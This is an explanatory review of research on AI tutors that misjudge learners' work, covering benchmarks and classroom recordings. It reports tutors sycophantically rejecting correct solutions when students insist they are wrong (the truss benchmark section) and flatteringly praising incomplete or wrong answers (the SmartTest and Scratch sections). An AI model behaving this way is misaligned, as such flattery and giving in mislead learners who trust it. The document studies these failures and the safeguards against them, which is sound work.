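*Beyond the Answer Key* (Mazdarani and Toxtli, 2026) tested how three small open-weight models judged standard and unusual solutions to simple equations such as 4x + 7 = 2x − 5. The usual first step is to subtract 2x from both sides, which leads to 2x = −12 and x = −6. A student could also start by doubling both sides to get 8x + 14 = 4x − 10, which leads to 4x = −24 and again x = −6. Doubling is unnecessary but valid. The models wrongly rejected 2% to 8% of the standard solutions and 76% to 85% of the unusual ones.

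The models seem to have compared each solution with a familiar pattern instead of checking whether each line followed from the one before. After extra training, one model, GPT-OSS 20B, accepted 95% of the valid unusual solutions, up from 24%. But it also detected fewer of the unusual solutions that reached the right answer through an invalid step, 57% instead of 72%, partly because it had become more likely to accept any solution.

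These models were grading, not tutoring, and few real students would solve an equation so oddly. In *MUSE*, Cen and Sonkar (2026) tested tutors in a Socratic setting with more natural alternative solutions. They instructed the tutor to ask "exactly one leading question" at a time. Each of the 150 programming problems had three valid solutions that differed in speed. The scripted student always proposed one of these, and it differed from the tutor's opening suggestion if there was one.

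In one dialogue, the student has to find two numbers in a list that add up to a target and suggests comparing each number with all the later ones. This works, though it is slow on long lists. The tutor, Llama 3.3 70B, calls it "a good start", says it is inefficient, and asks whether there is a way to store the numbers already seen. The reply is accurate, and the tutor's method is faster, but a beginner could easily conclude that their own method gives wrong answers.

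Cen and Sonkar tested four open-weight models as tutors, but none of the leading proprietary models. When the tutors opened with their own hint, they went along with a student's correctly reasoned approach only 34% to 47% of the time, depending on the model. When they opened by asking for the student's approach, the range was 46% to 59%. Asking first helped every model except Llama, but a tutor can ask for a student's idea and still steer them away from it.

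An answer key can make this problem worse. *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) reports that an LLM grader sometimes compared a student's proof directly with the instructor's and gave a lower mark if the approach was very different. A grader may also lack information about the course. *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026) describes a feedback tool that its makers tested on model solutions from a first-year course. Most of the problems the tool raised came up because it lacked information about what students were allowed to assume, such as whether they could use prime factorisation. The tool also found some real mistakes in the model solutions.

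### The cost of looking for hidden mistakes

A tutor that accepted any work ending in the right answer would avoid false alarms but miss errors in reasoning. A student solving (−8) − (−5) might reason that 8 minus 5 is 3 and that the answer must be negative because both numbers are. This gives the right answer, −3, but the same rule gives −3 for (−5) − (−8), where the correct answer is 3.

In *Catching The Correct Answer Trap*, Imran and Bulathwela (2026) tested models on written explanations from real students, including 61 with a right answer and flawed reasoning. Gemini 3 Flash caught 84% of these flawed explanations and accepted 94% of the sound ones. Two Llama models caught about as many flawed explanations but accepted only 55% and 68% of the sound ones.

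Even Gemini's 6% false alarm rate is a problem, because sound explanations are far more common than flawed ones that reach the right answer. Imran and Bulathwela estimate that Gemini would raise about four false alarms for every hidden misconception it found. Giving it more time to reason made it slightly worse overall. The researchers suggest asking students a follow-up question instead of declaring them right or wrong. That is sensible, provided the question doesn't imply that the student made a mistake. For example, asking the student to try (−5) − (−8) would expose the bad rule without casting doubt on a correct answer.

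Larger models also make fewer errors of other kinds when they respond to correct work. In *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation*, 95% of GPT-5's replies to correct solutions were free of factual errors, compared with 59% for the much smaller GPT-4.1-nano. GPT-5 judged the replies, so its own score may be inflated. SocraticLM scored 49%, and the researchers think it would have scored even lower if it hadn't often asked generic questions that had little to do with the student's work. Such questions can't contain many factual errors, so a test of factual accuracy can make an unhelpful tutor look better than it is.

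### Correct solutions that the student doubts

The test with the newest models, *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026), also involves correct work. It uses 200 problems about trusses, the frameworks of straight bars that hold up many bridges and roofs. The scripted student submits a correct solution but insists that it is wrong, says that friends, the professor and the textbook all get a different result, and asks where the mistake is. Here, sycophancy produces a false alarm, because a tutor that agrees with the student rejects correct work.

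The 13 models included GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1. The table shows seven of them.

| Model | Solved the problem itself | Confirmed the student's correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 95.0% | 98.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.0% | 96.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.0% | 92.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.5% | 90.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0% | 70.5% |
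| GLM-5.3-Flash | 74.0% | 46.5% |

Models sometimes reject correct solutions to problems they can solve. GPT-5.6 Sol solved almost as many problems as GPT-6 Astra but rejected about six times as many correct solutions. On problems they had solved themselves, models rejected the student's correct work between 1.6% (Gemini 4 Argon) and 50% (GLM-5.3-Flash) of the time.

The student's claim is also evidence. If a professor and a textbook both disagree with a solution, something is probably wrong, though the student may have copied the problem incorrectly. A good tutor would confirm the calculation and ask whether the problem was copied correctly. But these models had the whole problem and could check the work, and nearly all the failures were replies that called the solution wrong.

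Apostolakis and colleagues didn't include students who submitted correct work and simply asked if it was right. Some of the rejections may therefore come from a general tendency to find fault, not from giving in to the student. They also ran each problem only once per model and didn't instruct the models to tutor.

When the student's work did contain an error and the student asked neutrally whether it was correct, the models almost always noticed. Only 30 of about 2,800 replies called the flawed work correct. The conditions were easy, because the solutions were neatly typed and each had a single planted error, nearly always in the first or second step. Still, a strong current model seems fairly unlikely to miss an obvious error in a standard problem.

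False alarms also seem to be getting rarer in the best models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro confirmed 70.5% of correct solutions, and its later Gemini 4 Argon confirmed 98.5%, although the two models were about equally good at solving the problems. EduFrameTrap's results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 may therefore be out of date, but no one seems to have published results for their successors.

If the learner in the price dialogue had replied, "I must have got it wrong. Where's my mistake?", the tutor would have faced a milder version of the truss test. Gemini 4 Argon would probably have told the learner the answer was right, but a weaker model might well have looked for a mistake that wasn't there.

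## Recorded conversations between learners and AI tutors

The truss test gave each model a complete, neatly typed solution. A real learner may give the tutor a half-finished program or a one-word reply, and the tutor has to work out what the learner has done so far. In recordings of real sessions, most of the tutors' failures are missed errors and wrong statements. Some are misleading hints or questions, but none of the studies below counts those separately.

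### A voice tutor that could see the screen

*Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini* (Jacobs, Berning and Kiesler, 2026) analyses recordings of 23 German children, aged 9 to 13, who worked with a voice tutor in December 2025. Their tasks were in Scratch, a programming environment in which children build programs by snapping coloured blocks together. The tutor, a preview version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash voice model, heard each child through a headset and received images of the Scratch window. It had a short instruction to help "without revealing the solution". The first task was to make a cat walk in a square and finish where it started, facing the same way. Most of the children then began a second task, steering a starfish with the arrow keys.

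The tutor never gave a complete solution in a single turn, but it missed an error in 371 of the 603 turns that concerned errors (61.5%) and clearly identified one in only 151 (25%). In another 48 of these turns, it reported an error that did not exist. Excluding those 48 turns, it missed an error in 67%. Of all 1,170 turns about the tasks, 19.7% gave an incorrect instruction. For example, the tutor told one child to put a "point in direction minus 90" block under the down arrow, but in Scratch that block makes the sprite face left.

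In one turn, the tutor told a child to look closely at how the "move 10 steps" block "can be inserted into the repeat loop". That block was already correct, but the hint presupposes that it is in the wrong place. The price dialogue contains a similar false presupposition. A child who trusted the hint might take apart working code and leave the real mistake unfixed.

A tutor can miss an error without misleading the learner. In another exchange, a child changed the cat's step size to 20 while a mistake remained in the program. The tutor called the change a good idea and asked what happened when the program ran. Jacobs and colleagues classified this turn as factually correct but missing the error. Yet running a program is a good way to discover that it has a mistake, as in the debugging dialogue described earlier. Classifying a single turn doesn't show whether the tutor had missed the mistake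 or was waiting for the learner to discover it by running the program.

The 61.5% is also a share of turns, not of distinct errors. An error that the tutor overlooks for ten turns counts ten times, while one it catches immediately counts once. The share of errors that the tutor never caught could therefore be a lot lower. The main coder had also taught the classes and run the sessions, and the study has no measure of agreement between independent coders.

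### Why the tutor did worse than in its pilot

A month earlier, Berning had tested the tutor on 24 faulty Scratch programs, and it missed an error in only 8 of 51 error-related turns (15.7%). These misses still worried the researchers enough that they considered keeping the tutor away from children. They decided to let children use it with a time limit of about 45 minutes, a teacher in the room and a video explaining that the tutor could make mistakes.

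The pilot was easier for the tutor than the classroom. Each program had one planted error, and Berning opened each conversation by describing it in neutral terms, so the tutor had a rough description of the problem from the start. The models in the previous section's debugging test had similar help. In the classroom, the tutor had to detect the mistake on its own. Berning also spoke into a studio microphone in a quiet room. The children gave short answers and interrupted 220 times, and the microphones picked up 89 remarks or noises that weren't meant for the tutor.

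| | Pilot | Classroom |
|---|---|---|
| Missed errors, as a share of error-related turns | 15.7% | 61.5% |
| Turns with an incorrect instruction | 7.3% | 19.7% |
| Turns that fully fit what the learner had just said or done | 100% | 80.3% |
| Turns with a central factual error | 15.3% | 17.0% |

The last row suggests that the tutor's knowledge of Scratch was about equally patchy in both settings. But it got much worse at following what a particular child had done. Jacobs and colleagues can't determine whether the images, the children's speech or something else caused this. Google also replaced the model with a newer preview between the pilot and the lessons, so the two studies didn't test exactly the same tutor.

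Giving a tutor the program as text instead of a picture might help, and Jacobs and colleagues recommend that future tutors have direct access to the code. An older study, *GenAI Voice Mode in Programming Education* (Jacobs and Kiesler, 2025), suggests that this isn't enough by itself. Jacobs and Kiesler recorded nine ninth-graders learning Python with a voice version of GPT-4o. The tutor received each student's code as text, along with any error messages, but 28.6% of its 416 pieces of feedback were incorrect. It had particular trouble reading code aloud.

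Both voice models are now well behind the best text models. The results are more useful for understanding what happens when a tutor can't see the learner's work well than for estimating how often current tutors make mistakes.

### How the children responded

The children mostly went along with the tutor. Of their 1,216 spoken prompts, 90.8% answered a question, instruction or remark from the tutor, and the most common prompt was "yes". Only 4.4% corrected the tutor, including complaints about its pace, such as "I am not finished". Some corrections were precise. One child said, "No, it is not there", and read out the blocks that were on the screen. Another complained to someone else in the room that the tutor "says that is great" when told the program didn't run right.

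After the session, 9 of the 23 children (39.1%) said they trusted the tutor's answers to always be correct, though they had watched the warning video less than an hour before. Only 7 reported noticing that it sometimes talked nonsense or made mistakes, while 17 found its voice friendly and patient. The sample is small and from one school, but these results give little reason to think that children would catch many of a tutor's mistakes.

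The children had taken only six programming lessons, so they knew little they could use to challenge the tutor. They may also have said "yes" without understanding. Jacobs and colleagues cite research showing that young children often say they have understood when they haven't, and may show their confusion only through their behaviour, which a voice tutor doesn't pick up. In one conversation, a child answered "yes" and the tutor then confirmed that one block was properly inside another, although the screen showed that it wasn't. The tutor seems to have based its confirmation on the child's answer, and the child probably then believed the tutor.

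### A law tutor with an answer guide

Alimardani and Jane built SmartTest, a chatbot for criminal law students at the University of Wollongong in Australia, and describe it in *GenAI and the Mirage of Personalised Learning for All* (2025). SmartTest had both the questions and a guide to the answers, unlike the Scratch tutor, which had a description of each task but no solution. Alimardani and Jane told SmartTest to respond "in the Socratic style" without giving students any part of the answer. Students used it in class for up to ten minutes at a time.

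The conversations took place in 2023 with a chatbot running on that year's GPT-4, so the error rates below are historical. But some of the failures came from the answer guide, and a newer model can also be given a faulty guide.

| Round | Type of question | Conversations | Share with at least one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Problem scenario | 39 | 43.6% |
| 2 | Problem scenario | 43 | 53.5% |
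| 3 | Problem scenario | 38 | 39.5% |
| 4 | Short questions, some analysis needed | 26 | 26.9% |
| 5 | Short questions, answers of a few words | 32 | 6.3% |

In the problem scenarios, students had to name the legal rules and apply them to the facts to decide whether the prosecution could prove a crime. One rule was joint criminal enterprise, under which people who agree to commit a crime together can all be responsible for it. SmartTest asked a student to identify "the relevant laws that would apply to this issue" and gave a hint to consider the elements of a joint criminal enterprise. The student answered, "The Crimes Act". SmartTest called this "a good start" because the Act "would most likely have relevant laws".

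This was wrong because joint criminal enterprise comes from common law, meaning the decisions of judges, not from an act of parliament. Alimardani and Jane had not mentioned this in the answer guide, and the words "most likely" suggest that the model was guessing. The question may also have contributed to the mistake, since someone asked for "relevant laws" will naturally think of legislation. The tutor's approval gave the student a reason to keep the wrong answer.

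The two errors in the fifth round were identical. A question stated that about half of offenders reoffend within ten years and asked which aim of sentencing this showed to be ineffective. The guide listed two aims, rehabilitation and specific deterrence (discouraging this particular offender from committing another crime), so a gap in the guide can't explain the errors. Two students first answered "rehabilitation". SmartTest told them that another aim was involved, and both then tried "deterrence", which is incomplete because it can also mean discouraging other people. SmartTest replied "Bingo!" and then stated the full answer, including the word "specific", as if the students had said it.

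Students who gave the same words in a different order got better feedback. When they began with "deterrence" or "deterrence and rehabilitation", SmartTest corrected them or asked them to try again. Alimardani and Jane had tested many possible replies before the class, but not the order those two students used. They point out that the round would have had no errors if the two had answered in another order. A low error rate in 32 conversations therefore depends partly on which replies students happen to give.

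The researchers define errors broadly, to include confusing feedback and praise for a partial answer, even if the correct answer follows. In one conversation, a student had to explain whether a defendant's schizophrenia had influenced her behaviour, but said only that she would have had the condition at the time. SmartTest replied "Absolutely correct!" and then supplied the missing point, that voices had convinced her that her neighbour was evil. A student who stops reading at the praise may think that mentioning the diagnosis is enough.

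In another conversation, SmartTest praised a student's answer and then asked what sentence reduction an offender would get for pleading guilty at least 14 days before trial. The student typed "yay", apparently in response to the praise. SmartTest told the student that this was absolutely correct and that the reduction was 10%. Accepting "yay" as a correct answer was an error, but it is hard to see what false belief about sentencing it could produce.

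The definition leaves out some questions that matter here. SmartTest often gave away the next step in the form of a question. After a student had covered the first element of larceny, a form of theft, it asked for the second and immediately added, "Does the property belong to another?" This leads to the right answer, so it doesn't count as an error. But the student only has to say yes, as with the second question in the price dialogue, and a tutor that had identified the wrong element could ask about it in the same way.

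### What happened when the researchers tried newer models

Alimardani and Jane later replayed five conversations in which GPT-4 had done badly, using GPT-4 again and six newer OpenAI models, the latest from February 2025. They stopped each conversation just before the unsatisfactory reply, had each model write that reply three times, and scored it out of 5.

On average, GPT-4o scored 2.0 points higher than GPT-4, GPT-4.5 scored 1.9 higher and GPT-4 Turbo 1.3 higher. Two models built to reason for longer, o1 and o3-mini, scored only 0.6 and 0.1 higher, and the smaller o1-mini scored 0.7 lower. The same model could give very different replies to the same conversation. One of o3-mini's three attempts scored 3.5 points above another.

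The University of Wollongong's *Researchers created a chatbot to help teach a university law class*, a summary that Alimardani and Jane wrote for a general audience, reports that newer models didn't consistently do better and were sometimes worse. That is accurate, but five of the six improved on average, a more encouraging result than the summary suggests. The scores covered both giving away answers and missing errors, so a model could improve by doing less of either. Five conversations are too few to rank models, and they were chosen because GPT-4 had failed in them, so the test can't detect new kinds of mistake. The test included no models released in the past year and a half, so it isn't evidence that today's models would fail in the same places.

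### Chatbots that teachers built

*EduWild* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of subjects and more recent models. The researchers collected 900 conversations between February 2025 and July 2026 with 35 chatbots that college educators built and shared, mostly for their students. Most of the chatbots built in the project ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4 when the researchers exported the data, but some earlier conversations presumably used older models.

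An LLM judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, checked each conversation for 29 kinds of failure and found incorrect content in 91 of them (10.1%). The most common failure, found in 53.8% of conversations, was skipping a step the educator had asked for, such as first checking what the student already knew. A chatbot that skipped that check would more easily misjudge the student, even if its next statement were true.

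Six of the codes concern misdiagnosis:

- teaching a procedure without first finding out what the student knows or has tried
- pitching an explanation at the wrong level
- missing an error
- marking a correct answer as wrong
- ignoring a student who says they are confused, frustrated or short of time
- misunderstanding what the student is asking for

The codebook illustrates a missed error with a student who writes 7 × 8 = 54 and a chatbot that replies, "Exactly right, well done." Its example of a false alarm is a chatbot that rejects a valid proof because it differs from the model answer. Both examples are invented. Neither failure is among the six that appeared in more than 10% of conversations, so each occurred in at most 90. The "Incorrect content" category also includes misgraded answers, so the categories overlap and their rates can't be added.

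These rates probably understate the risk in tutoring. Only 8 of the 35 chatbots were mainly meant to help people learn a subject. Others answered questions about a syllabus or helped with a task, and a student who asks for a due date shows the chatbot no work that it could misjudge. More than a quarter of the conversations ended after a single exchange. Chatbots could have missed errors at a much higher rate in the conversations where a student made one than across all 900.

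The judge's reliability on rare failures is also less certain than its overall score suggests. Across all 29 codes combined, it agreed closely with two human coders on 45 conversations (a kappa of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). At a rate of 10%, only four or five of those conversations would contain incorrect content, so the check is weak evidence of how reliably the judge recognises a false alarm.

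Two other failures could mislead a student even when the chatbot says nothing false. In 21.1% of conversations, the chatbot asked several questions at once and the student answered at most one. In the codebook's example, a student replies "yes" to four questions, so it is unclear what the student has agreed to. In 5.7%, the chatbot kept asking guiding questions when the student was clearly stuck or only needed a fact. In 34 of these roughly 51 conversations, the chatbot also repeated itself. The preschoolers in the sticker experiments often took a repeated question as a sign that they were wrong. Students may do the same when a chatbot is just stuck in a loop, though Liu and colleagues didn't examine this.

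### From errors per turn to errors per conversation

The Scratch figures are rates per turn, while those for SmartTest and EduWild are rates per conversation. Per-conversation rates are normally higher because a conversation counts if any of its many turns contains an error.

Suppose that each turn has the same chance, e, of containing an error, and that the turns are independent. The chance that one turn has no error is 1 − e, and the chance that n turns in a row have none is (1 − e)ⁿ. The chance of at least one error is therefore:

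1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) gives one low estimate of e, 0.1%. It reports a trial in which human tutors checked the model's messages. At that rate, the chance of at least one error in 50 turns is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%. The Scratch tutor made a central factual error in 17% of its turns, so its chance of at least one in 10 turns is 1 − 0.83¹⁰, or about 84%. The middle row below uses an invented rate for comparison.

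| Chance of an error in each turn | At least one in 10 turns | At least one in 50 turns |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 17% | 84% | Over 99.9% |

Even if a tutor is wrong only once in a hundred turns, a learner who takes 50 turns with it has about a two-in-five chance of encountering an error. The Scratch sessions averaged about 51 turns on the tasks.

The formula can also be used in reverse to estimate the error rate per message. A typical EduWild conversation contained about four chatbot messages. If 10.1% of such conversations had incorrect content, the rate per message would be about 2.6%. This is far below the Scratch tutor's 17%, although the two studies defined errors differently and the estimate uses a median length when actual lengths varied widely.

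A tutor's errors aren't independent from turn to turn. A tutor that misreads a program may keep misreading it until the child changes something, and a faulty answer guide can cause the same error whenever a student reaches the affected question. Some learners are also harder to follow than others. Across sessions, the share of Scratch turns without any factual fault ranged from 46% to 94%, and the share of missed errors ranged from 0% to 82%.

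When errors cluster like this, fewer conversations contain an error than the formula predicts, but the affected ones contain more. Suppose half of all conversations have an error rate of 4% per turn and the other half 30%. The average is still 17%. Over 10 turns, about 34% of the first half and 97% of the second would contain an error, or 65% overall, compared with the 84% that the formula gives. In the extreme case, 17% of conversations would be wrong in every turn and the rest would have no errors.

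Clustered errors are probably worse than scattered ones. A series of questions based on the same misreading can be consistent, so the learner is less likely to notice the problem than when a single odd question contradicts the rest of a good conversation. The formula gives the chance that a tutor makes an error, but the error may not mislead anyone, because the learner may ignore it or a later turn may repair it.

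### Whether learners follow the tutor's lead

Learners sometimes ignore a tutor's questions. Neagu, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors*, measured how often this happens in nine collections of tutoring chats. (They report a total of 9,490 chats, but the numbers in their table add up to 9,098.) An LLM judge scored how far students took up the tutor's framing, from −1 for students who set their own direction to +1 for students who followed the tutor's.

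In four collections used to develop or test AI tutors, where the "student" was often an LLM or someone playing a role, average uptake was between 0.59 and 0.80. Uptake was lower when university students used chatbots designed to guide them, at 0.36 for a writing tutor and 0.30 for a science and engineering tutor. It was close to zero for two chatbots that weren't designed to guide learners. Uptake was 0.68 among Khanmigo's users, but Khan Academy had selected those conversations as examples of effective use.

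Neagu and colleagues suggest that students face few social consequences for ignoring a chatbot, since nobody is there to find them rude or incapable. In one of the four high-scoring collections, real pupils chatted with human tutors and their uptake was 0.76, which supports this to some extent. But those pupils were younger, and the tutor opened the conversation with a question, so the presence of a person isn't the only difference.

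An example on Neagu and colleagues' poster shows how setting their own direction could protect learners. A student working with Khanmigo recognised a quadratic equation, and the tutor asked for the quadratic formula. The student instead proposed a way of factorising, asking, "can I solve this using the a*c method?" A learner who works through a second method has an independent check on the tutor. But students also score low on uptake when they refuse to answer questions and demand the solution. A tutor with a wrong answer will then state it outright, and the student may copy it.

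The children in the Scratch study seem to have followed their tutor much more readily than these university students did, but the two studies measured this differently. Jacobs and colleagues counted a child's correct reply, wrong reply or "yes" as a response to the tutor, while Neagu and colleagues also count "I don't know" as following it. The uptake scores are also approximate. Human raters agreed with the judge on 79% of the chats they reviewed, but on only 57% of those where the student mostly followed the tutor and added something of their own.

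*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) found that in a two-year school experiment with Khanmigo, the typical student messaged the tutor in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Such infrequent use limits both the harm and the good a tutor can do.

### What learners believe afterwards

A transcript records what a learner typed or said, which may not be what they believed. A child who says "yes" to a false claim about the blocks may have accepted it, wanted to get on with the task, or not understood the question. High uptake doesn't show which explanation is right, because Neagu and colleagues measured whether students followed the tutor's framing, not whether doing so helped them learn.

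None of these studies tested whether mistakes made with the tutor lasted. The children in the Scratch study filled in a questionnaire about their experience but took no later test of what they had learned, and their teacher sometimes helped with the tasks. The law tutors went over the correct answers with the class after each round, so any later answers from those students would reflect the correction as well as the error. The EduWild users were anonymous, so nobody can connect a faulty conversation to a student's later work.

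Researchers can't tell from a learner's final answer alone whether the tutor misled the learner. The learner may have believed a wrong answer before the conversation, or may have been misled along the way and still reached the right one. To attribute a false belief to the tutor, researchers need to know what the learner thought beforehand, but most transcripts start with a request for help and so don't include this.

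A learner's later comments sometimes reveal part of what they thought of a tutor's response. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), a computer science student, asked to explain a piece of code, wrote that it copied a list while "disposing non-string variables". The code actually removed the strings, but the AI tutor accepted the explanation as conceptually correct. The student discovered the mistake only when the tutor displayed model answers, and remarked that an error like this was "expected" from an AI. Had the conversation ended one message earlier, the transcript would have shown the wrong answer and the tutor's approval, but not whether the student had any doubts.

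## Trials of tutors that are given the answer or checked by a person

Designers can guard against many of the failures in those recordings by giving the tutor the right answer, having a program mark the learner's work, having a teacher read every message before the learner does, or adding instructions that make the model more careful. Researchers have tried all of these safeguards with real people and measured how much people learned or how often a chatbot failed, but nobody counted how many learners reached a wrong conclusion because of a misleading question. The trials are therefore good evidence about whether a tutor with these safeguards can teach, but only indirect evidence about whether the safeguards prevent misleading scaffolding.

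### Marking the answer before the tutor replies

In the fence experiment by Asher and colleagues, the model never had to decide whether a learner had reached the right equation. A short program did that first, and then chose the model's instructions:

1. The program compares the learner's latest equation with the correct one.
2. If the equation is right, the program tells the model to confirm it, explain briefly why it is right, and stop.
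3. If it is wrong, the program tells the model so, supplies the correct equation and a written explanation, and asks for guiding questions.
4. If the learner still has no correct equation after six replies, the program tells the model to state the answer and explain it.

Giving the tutor the correct equation helps keep it from steering learners toward a wrong one, and the program's verdict helps keep it from missing errors or flagging correct work. The tutor can still give an ambiguous hint, but a learner who misreads it will probably submit another wrong equation, which the program will catch. Because of the six-reply limit, a learner who stays in the chat should eventually see the right answer even if the hints don't help.

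The second step also makes the tutor's questions a more reliable sign of a mistake. This tutor had instructions to stop asking questions once the equation was correct, so a new question meant that the learner hadn't finished, as learners would expect from a helpful teacher.

Asher and colleagues recruited adults online and turned away 470 who could already solve a screening problem. They randomly assigned 400 others to four groups of about 100. All four groups worked through the same three practice problems. After each attempt, one group saw only the correct equation. A second group also saw a standard explanation, and a third got the standard explanation plus an LLM's account of their particular error. The fourth group talked to the Socratic tutor, which ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash. Everyone then took a five-question test without help.

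| Feedback during practice | Score on practised skills | Score on a fence with a missing side | Score on a problem combining several skills | Practice time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct equation only | 41% | 66% | 46% | 6.8 min |
| Standard explanation | 48% | 64% | 41% | 6.8 min |
| Standard and personal explanation | 42% | 60% | 36% | 7.3 min |
| Socratic tutor | 54% | 66% | 42% | 13.3 min |

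The tutor brought learners to a correct equation after 131 of their 206 errors (the 64% mentioned earlier). On the practised skills, its group scored 9 percentage points above the average of the two explanation groups, or 0.24 standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores vary. The result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), but the researchers had publicly predicted that the tutor would bring no benefit, so they weren't looking for one.

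The tutor's group also practised for almost twice as long, and the others might have caught up if they had spent that time on more problems. The test came right after the session, so the experiment can't show whether the advantage lasted. Learners who resolved more of their errors did better on the test, but more capable learners would probably have done both.

No group had a Socratic tutor without the correct equation and the marking program. The experiment therefore shows that a tutor with these safeguards can teach beginners, but not how much worse it would have done without them. Asher and colleagues didn't count misleading hints, but they have published all the transcripts, so someone else could count them.

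### Knowing the answer and misreading the learner

One published chat shows the kind of questioning that the safeguards leave to the model. The dog daycare problem involves 500 feet of fencing and a 10-foot gate in one of the sides of length x. The participant typed x + 2y = 500. The tutor asked for the perimeter of a rectangle with no gate, and the participant answered 2x + 2y = 500. The tutor then asked how a 10-foot gate that needs no fencing would change the total. The participant replied, "we don't need that side so I removed one x", and went back to x + 2y = 500.

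The tutor had started with the wrong diagnosis. Its first question suits someone who has forgotten that a rectangle has four sides, but this participant had left out a side on purpose, thinking the gate took up all of it. The tutor had the correct equation throughout, but couldn't work out from it which of these two mistakes had led to x + 2y = 500. Its second question was accurate, but the participant interpreted it to fit the same false idea.

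The tutor then told the participant they were "definitely on the right track" and asked whether the gate filled the entire side or just a 10-foot section. That question finally addressed the mistake, and the participant wrote 2x + 2y − 10 = 500. In a chat without outside marking, a learner could easily have taken the praise as approval of x + 2y = 500, but here the program would have kept rejecting that equation.

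A program that marks only the finished answer can treat a correct step like a wrong answer, as the same chat shows. The participant wrote 2x + 2y = 500, which correctly answered the tutor's question about a fence with no gate. But it didn't solve the whole problem, so the program would have sent the model the instruction for answers that are "INCORRECT or INCOMPLETE". The model still treated the step as correct and replied "Spot on!" A weaker model might have taken the program's verdict literally and told the participant that the step was wrong.

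A program that checks only the result will also accept a right answer reached by bad reasoning, such as the faulty rule described earlier that happens to give −3 for (−8) − (−5). Asher and colleagues' tutor was instructed to stop once a student gave the right answer, so it could not detect such a rule.

One remedy is to have a program check each step before the tutor replies. In algebra, it can test whether each line follows from the one before. In the price problem, it could confirm that 100 becomes 120 and that 20% of 120 is 24. A programming tutor can run the student's code, as one of the papers described earlier recommends. In both cases, the model can discuss the work without having to judge it. A program can't check an essay or a historical argument this way, and using a second LLM as the checker brings back the risk of false alarms.

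Step-by-step checking shows where the work went wrong, but the tutor still has to infer why. SmartTest, the law tutor with the answer guide, made some of its errors by misjudging what students meant even when the guide contained the answer.

### A teacher who reads every draft

A person can catch problems that a marking program can't, such as a bad diagnosis or a confusing hint. In the trial reported in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, 17 qualified teachers read every message from LearnLM, Google's teaching model, before a student saw it. They could approve the draft, edit it or write their own, and were to send only messages they would be satisfied to send as their own. In principle, this review covers all four ways that guidance goes wrong, if the teacher notices the problem.

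The trial ran in five British secondary schools in May and June 2025, with 165 students aged 13 to 15 who were using Eedi, a mathematics website that marks multiple-choice questions. When a student got the first question in a unit wrong, the website offered help. One group got a prewritten hint for the wrong option they had chosen. The other group chatted with either a human tutor or LearnLM supervised by a tutor, which the website picked at random each time. Students couldn't see which they had.

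LearnLM also had a lot of help before any teacher read its drafts. Its instructions included the question, the student's wrong answer and an explanation of the misconception that Eedi associates with that answer. It was instructed to write a short Socratic reply to help the student find the mistake without giving the answer away.

| Help after a wrong answer | Right on the second try | Right at some point later in the unit | Right on the first question of the next unit |
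|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-written hint | 65.4% | 86.8% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor alone | 91.2% | 94.9% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM with a human supervisor | 93.0% | 95.4% | 66.2% |

These figures adjust for how well students did before the trial. Both kinds of tutoring clearly beat the written hints at getting students to fix a mistake. The last column is the best measure of learning because students answered a question on a new topic without help. LearnLM's lead over human tutors on that measure was 5.5 percentage points, with a plausible range from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. This suggests that supervised LearnLM did about as well as the human tutors did by themselves, and possibly better.

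The trial can't show what months with LearnLM would do, because its measure covers only the same day and the website switched students between human tutors and LearnLM from one session to the next. The teachers might also have improved by watching LearnLM. Three of the five teachers the researchers interviewed said they had learned from its questions.

### What the teachers removed

LearnLM wrote 3,617 drafts, and the teachers sent 74.4% of them unedited. Afterwards, the teachers reviewed the 926 drafts they had changed and found five with factual errors. The 0.1% error rate in the previous section comes from those five drafts. It is probably too low, because nobody reviewed the 2,691 unedited drafts in the same way, so it leaves out any error that a teacher overlooked and approved. If the teachers had missed one error for every one they caught, the rate would be nearly 0.3%, which is still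 low.

The five errors are more interesting than their number. One was a stray phrase in Chinese, and another asked for three numbers where the teacher's version asked for two. The other three seem to misstate what the student had answered:

- LearnLM asked about the answer "Certain", and the teacher changed it to "Impossible".
- LearnLM read a student's option as 0.3, and the teacher changed it to 0.5.
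- LearnLM wrote, "So you're saying the highest common factor of 6 and 9 is 2?" The teacher changed the 2 to a 3.

The highest common factor of 6 and 9 is 3. If the student gave that answer, LearnLM was about to attribute a wrong one to them and ask how they got it. All three cases look like failures to follow the student rather than mathematical errors, and an answer key wouldn't have prevented them.

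The students never saw these errors, so the learning results do not show how they would have responded to them. The results also do not show how well LearnLM would have taught alone, because teachers changed a quarter of its drafts before students saw them, though sometimes only to delete an emoji.

A message can also mislead without containing a factual error. About a third of the edits (33.6%, or roughly 311 drafts) made a message clearer or fitted it better to the context. In one case, a student was reading a graph, and LearnLM's draft was a question about what subtracting 0 from 20 would "tell you in this context". The teacher asked instead how many students were in the class. Nothing in the draft was false, but the student could easily have misread it. Some of these drafts might have misled students had they been sent, but the researchers had no category for misleading scaffolding.

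The most common reason for an edit was pacing (44.3%). Typically, a student had found the right answer, LearnLM generated a question about why it was right, and the teacher let the student move on instead. Teachers did this because students were getting annoyed, but it may also have kept some students from doubting a right answer. Their edits roughly matched the rule that Asher and colleagues wrote into their program.

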